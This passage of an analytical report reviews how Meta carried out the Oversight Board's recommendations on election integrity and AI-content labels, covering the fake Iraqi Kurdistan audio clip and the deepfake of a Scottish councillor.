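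Some of this is unfair to the Board, which doesn't moderate Facebook. Most of the failings that West and White describe are Meta's. They judged the Board's work on elections by a transparency report on the second half of 2023, and didn't mention the white paper, whose first two lessons ask for much of what they wanted. The Board can also point to an audit of Meta's lists of banned slurs in 22 countries that voted in 2024. (West and White dismissed the work on those lists as a quick fix.)

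The 41.8% figure and the Board's own figure of 74% are closer than they seem, because unfinished work counts against Meta in the first and in its favor in the second.

The criticism of staffing is harder to answer. On 29 April 2024, three days before the white paper came out, the chair of the Board's trust announced layoffs that, according to West and White, would affect administrative, research and translation staff. The Oversight Board later confirmed that it had made "targeted budget cuts" that year to concentrate on its most effective work. The Board was therefore telling companies to invest in local languages while apparently losing some of its own translators.

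### The missing measures of success

Outsiders would need figures on how well Meta's election work performs to know whether the company had followed the white paper's advice. The Board had asked for these figures in June 2023. During the Brazilian case, Meta told the Board that it had no particular metrics for the success of its election work and no data on how common specific election claims were on its platforms.

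The Board recommended that Meta develop and publish a framework with metrics and a goal for each, report on individual countries, and disclose any changes it made as a result. In Meta's *Video of Brazilian General's Speech* (2023), the company committed to "implementing fully" and cited its existing reports as evidence of its monitoring. One of them, Meta's *2022 Brazilian Election by the Numbers* (2022), reported that over 30 million people had clicked on election labels that Meta had put on 74 million pieces of content. Those numbers measure how widely Meta applied the labels and how many people clicked on them, but don't show whether Meta caught calls to storm Congress.

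When the white paper came out, Meta had promised the framework for the latter part of 2024, and the Oversight Board said it was watching closely because the matter was urgent. That December, Meta (2024) published a report on Brazil, which had held local elections in October. Over three months, Meta had removed more than 1.9 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, and over half a million each for hate speech and for bullying. The report also gave "proactive rates", the share of the content Meta acted on that it found before any user reported it. The rate excludes harmful posts that neither Meta nor its users catch, so it can be close to 100% while many of them stay up. It also doesn't show how many removals were mistakes.

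Meta does seem to have developed better metrics for its own use. *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) introduced a report on 27 February 2025, and in an appendix to that report Meta listed the recommendation as "In Progress". Meta had used data from elections in the first half of 2024 to refine metrics for how common violations were, how fast it responded when they increased, and how accurate its enforcement was. These are close to what the Board had asked for, but Meta was still discussing how to share them.

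On 20 October 2026, more than three years after the recommendation, the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta still published no metrics on how effective its election enforcement was (Oversight Board, 2026). Their statement followed two new errors. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections, and had wrongly restricted President Lula's advertising accounts under its fraud rules while he was running for re-election. The co-chairs asked why No Kings wasn't in cross-check, a program that gives selected accounts human review before Meta acts against them, and thought the Lula case should have gone to expert reviewers. If Meta published accuracy figures for each election, outsiders could tell whether such mistakes were becoming more common.

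## Meta's labels and the fake audio from Iraqi Kurdistan

On 5 April 2024, Meta accepted all three recommendations from the Oversight Board's Biden ruling, issued two months earlier. It told the Board it would start labelling AI-made content in May and stop removing videos under the 2020 rule in July. It left the gap so that people could get used to disclosing their use of AI before the removals ended.

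The Board was only partly responsible for Meta's new policy. Meta had begun reviewing the old rule in spring 2023, months before the Board consulted anyone about manipulated media. Meta talked to more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries, most of whom wanted removal only for the highest-risk content. It also surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82% favored warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they never said, though favoring labels doesn't mean preferring them to removal. The Board's influence is clearest in the scope of the new policy. Meta conceded that the old rule was too narrow, and repeated the Board's point that faked actions matter as much as faked speech.

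Meta reported that it was implementing the second recommendation in full, but it did only half of it. It brought the policy together in one place, as the Board had asked, but didn't name a harm beyond people being misled. The new wording limits the policy to media with a high risk of "materially deceiving the public" about something important, which is still deception. Meta could point out that a separate rule covers interference with voting, but the wording gives little idea of when deception becomes risky enough for a label, and Meta later relied on that vagueness in the case of a Scottish councillor.

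The Board didn't object at the time. Its statement welcoming the changes, *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, covers the labels and the wider scope but doesn't address harm.

### The three labels

Meta described its labels to the Oversight Board during the Kurdistan case, and the table follows the Board's account in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*.

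| Label | When Meta applies it | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Meta's software finds metadata from an AI tool in a still image, or the uploader discloses the use of AI in an image, video or recording | AI played some part in making the content |
| High Risk | The content could seriously deceive the public on an important matter, and there are reliable signs that someone created or altered it digitally | "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real" |
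| High Risk AI | The same conditions hold, and there are reliable signs that someone used AI | "This content was digitally created or altered with AI to seem real" |

None of the three labels makes Meta show a post to fewer people, as a fact-checker's rating can, or stop recommending it. Someone who tries to reshare an image or video with a High Risk label may get a warning first, unless it is a Facebook reel or an Instagram story.

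The candidate who never took money from a mining company would get uneven protection from this system. If someone cut the word "never" out of her speech without using AI, the AI Info label wouldn't apply, and viewers would see a notice only if Meta's staff noticed the video and judged it high risk. If someone cloned her voice to fake a confession, the label would apply in principle, but Meta can't detect AI audio automatically, so labeling would depend on the forger disclosing the use of AI.

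Meta changed the general label twice in 2024. In July it replaced "Made with AI" with "AI Info", after photographers complained that the old label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched. In September it moved the label on AI-edited content into a menu, but kept it in plain view on AI-generated content. The September change made the label less of a nuisance to photographers, but it went against the Board's advice to put labels on the media itself. A real photograph altered with AI can be as misleading as an invented one, and viewers would now have to open a menu to find the label.

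The Oversight Board later published figures for 29 days in October 2024, the month of the Kurdish election. People saw over 360 million items with an AI label on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked to learn more on 6 million of the Facebook items (about 1.7%) and 13 million of the Instagram items (about 3.9%). The share of viewers who clicked could be quite different, since one item may reach a single person and another millions.

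These figures are for AI labels in general, so they don't show how often Meta used High Risk labels, which matter more in an election. They count an AI-made picture of a cat the same as a fake speech by a candidate. They also don't match the test the Board had set in the Biden case, which was how many times Meta applied the labels in the first 90 days, a period that ended in August.

### What happened to the Kurdistan clip

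The Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) and the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK) dominate Iraqi Kurdistan. They fought a civil war from 1994 to 1998, and each still has its own security forces. Renewed tension between them delayed the parliamentary election for years, until 20 October 2024. Political parties or their leaders fund most of the local media.

Less than two weeks before the vote, a news outlet funded by the KDP posted a two-minute audio clip on its Facebook page, which had about 4 million followers. The caption presented it as a recorded conversation between Bafel and Qubad Talabani, brothers and senior figures in the PUK, about their "sinister plans". The clip had an English voiceover, with subtitles in English and Sorani Kurdish. One man assures the other that their side is guaranteed at least 30 seats, but says they must get rid of 11 seats the KDP has been exploiting. The other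 agrees and wants the result to look legitimate. The outlet later told the Oversight Board that a political party had released the audio and that the outlet had shared it simply as local news.

A user reported the post as misinformation on the day it appeared, and Meta's system closed the report automatically. A system meant to catch posts before they go viral also flagged it for review, but Meta closed that review because the post wasn't spreading enough. Meta also closed a report from a second user. When that user appealed, Meta left the post up based on a score from a classifier, a program that sorts content automatically. The user then appealed to the Board. The post eventually got about 200,000 views but fewer than 100 shares.

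A day later, Meta identified other posts of the same audio on the outlet's Facebook and Instagram pages and on the KDP's Facebook page. A team that Meta had set up for the election found three of these, with over 1.5 million views between them. To check whether the audio was genuine, Meta consulted a news organisation based outside Iraqi Kurdistan and a member of its Trusted Partner network of NGOs and researchers.

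The assessors noticed that the conversation was stilted and lacked the natural rhythm of turn-taking. The background sound was disjointed, and ratings from AI detection tools also suggested the clip was fake. Such tools make mistakes, and the Board calls the clip only "likely manipulated". Meta put a High Risk label on the three posts. It didn't need proof to do so, because the label states only that content *may* have been altered.

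Meta didn't label the post that users had reported. On these figures, that post accounted for a little under an eighth of the four posts' views, so Meta labeled the copies that most people saw. It is harder to judge how much this helped, because the Board didn't report how many of the 1.5 million views came before the labels.

The KDP won the most seats and the PUK came second. Some people who commented on the outlet's post believed the audio was real, but there is no good evidence on whether it changed any votes.

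### The Board's findings

In June 2025, the Board overturned Meta's decision and required a label on the post. It thought removal unnecessary, even for a convincing fake so close to a vote. A label would tell people that the audio was probably fabricated without Meta having to decide whether anyone had planned to rig the election. (Judging by the experiments on deepfake warnings, this is the kind of case in which the argument for labels is weakest.)

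The Board found that Meta could automatically detect and label AI-made still images, but not video or audio. Meta's automatic labels therefore covered only still images, the one medium the Board had set aside in the Biden case. Meta had hinted at this limit in its April 2024 reply, when it promised to label AI-made audio, video and images "that we can detect" but described technical signals only for images.

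A more basic problem was that Meta didn't translate its labels into any form of Kurdish, although people can set Facebook to Sorani Kurdish. So even on the three labelled posts, people who used Facebook in Sorani could read the fake's subtitles but couldn't read the warning in Sorani. The Board gave no figure for how many voters this affected. Meta also had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers available during the election. This is much better evidence for the white paper's lesson on neglected countries than the white paper had, because the lack of local-language support weakened one of Meta's safeguards in a specific election.

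The Board also questioned why a company with Meta's technical resources relied on a news organisation and a Trusted Partner to tell it whether audio was fake. It saw little need for two High Risk labels. Meta explained that the two wordings let it convey how sure it was and whether AI was involved. That seems reasonable to me in principle, but a busy user may not notice the difference between "may have been" and "was".

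### Should Meta label posts that debunk a fake?

Meta had promised after the Biden ruling to label every identical copy of manipulated media. It told the Board it hadn't done so here because some people might have posted the audio to debunk or condemn it, and labels on those posts could confuse users.

The worry has some basis. If a journalist posts a video that plays the clip and explains why it sounds fake, a notice that "this content" may have been digitally altered could make viewers doubt the journalist. The Board replied that Meta had no evidence of such confusion, and that labelling only some copies was more likely to mislead people, because they may assume that an unlabelled copy is genuine. In this case, the same outlet had posted both labelled and unlabelled copies.

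I think the Board is clearly right about the Kurdistan post. The outlet's caption presented the clip as a real conversation about a sinister plot rather than debunking it, and anyone at Meta who read the caption could have seen that. Meta's argument is a reason to check each copy's caption before labelling it. That is slow with thousands of copies, but here there were only four.

Meta replied to the recommendations in August 2025, saying it would implement both in part (*Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, 2025). When it applies a High Risk label, it now considers adding the content to a matching bank so that its software also labels identical copies. It kept an exception for posts that clearly condemn or debunk the content. Meta gave the example of a fake video of a world leader with a caption saying it "is clearly AI and false".

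This compromise is sensible in principle, but Meta didn't explain how it would recognise a debunking caption at scale, especially in a language for which it has no fact-checkers. The commitment is also narrower than the recommendation, which covered "identical or similar" content, so it may not cover a copy with a few seconds trimmed off. Similar copies were an issue in a later case, the Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, about a video posted during a political crisis in the Philippines in 2025. The Board found that the video was nearly identical to content that fact-checkers had already reviewed, and thought Meta should have given it a High Risk label.

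Meta reported that its labels were available in over 70 languages and promised to work towards matching the languages of its apps. It didn't commit to adding Sorani Kurdish, or give a date. The Board had asked Meta to publish which languages its labels were available in, and Kurdish users can't find out from a total whether theirs is included.

Detection hadn't improved much by March 2026, when the Oversight Board ruled in a case about the conflict between Israel and Iran. A video still got an AI Info label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or someone escalated the post to Meta's policy team, which rarely happened. Some members now wanted Meta to also reduce the reach of posts with High Risk AI labels, which suggests that they no longer thought a label was enough.

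### The faked Scottish councillor

In September 2026, the Board had a chance to reconsider the choice between labels and removal. A Facebook user had posted a video in November 2025 of a Labour councillor in Scotland, apparently made with AI. In it she welcomes refugees "even if they rape our women", on the grounds that white people commit rape too. She never said this. The voice and face were slightly out of sync, but the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes the video as realistic. The album containing the video got more than 5,000 views.

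Two people, including the councillor, reported the video, and both appealed when Meta left it up. Much as in the Kurdistan case, no human at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeals.

After the Board selected the case, Meta's experts reviewed the video and decided that it needed no label. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, they reasoned that the video had not been posted during an election or a crisis, was satirical, and had attracted little engagement. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) adds that the video seemed "intended for comedic effect".

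These reasons aren't very convincing. Immigration was intensely debated in Britain, including before the Scottish elections of May 2026, though this councillor wasn't standing. The album's caption accused her of tax evasion, which doesn't suggest a joke. Low engagement is an odd reason to withhold a label, because a label does the most good before many people have seen the post. If Meta's rule had named the harms it was meant to prevent, as the Board recommended in 2024, it would have been easier to tell whether the absence of an election should matter.

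The Board ordered Meta to remove the video for hate speech, not for being fake. Most members thought it accused refugees as a whole of sexual violence, whereas Meta had read it as a claim about some refugees. A minority disagreed because they thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed views and was political speech, which needs a higher threshold for removal.

The members then considered what should happen if the video had not been hate speech, and split three ways:

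- The majority wanted a High Risk AI label and thought removal for misinformation would go too far.
- One minority thought even that label too restrictive and preferred the ordinary AI Info label.
- Another minority would have removed the video, because the harm was grave and because Meta doesn't in practice apply many AI labels.

The argument for removal seriously challenges the Board's position since the Biden case, because a label that Meta rarely applies protects hardly anyone. But I don't think this means Meta should switch to removal, since most of these failures happened before anyone chose between labelling a post and removing it. If nobody at Meta reviews a report, the company won't remove the post either. The argument is stronger for posts like this one, which Meta eventually examined and still left unlabelled.

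The majority asked for better labelling. It wanted Meta to use High Risk labels in more situations, do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, and increase penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it. It also wanted more data on when Meta applies AI labels, more than two and a half years after the Board first asked for a count. Bell (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* that the Board also wanted Meta to prioritise AI content that users report. That might help more than any change to the labels, because Meta had closed so many reports unread.

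Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across this case and a second one decided the same day, about an AI-altered video that mocked a young Muslim campaigner. Meta promised in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) to carry out the ruling on the video within seven days and to respond to the recommendations later. Its 60 days to respond ran out on 16 November 2026. Meta had posted no response on that case by 23 October, and there seem to be no news reports of one since.
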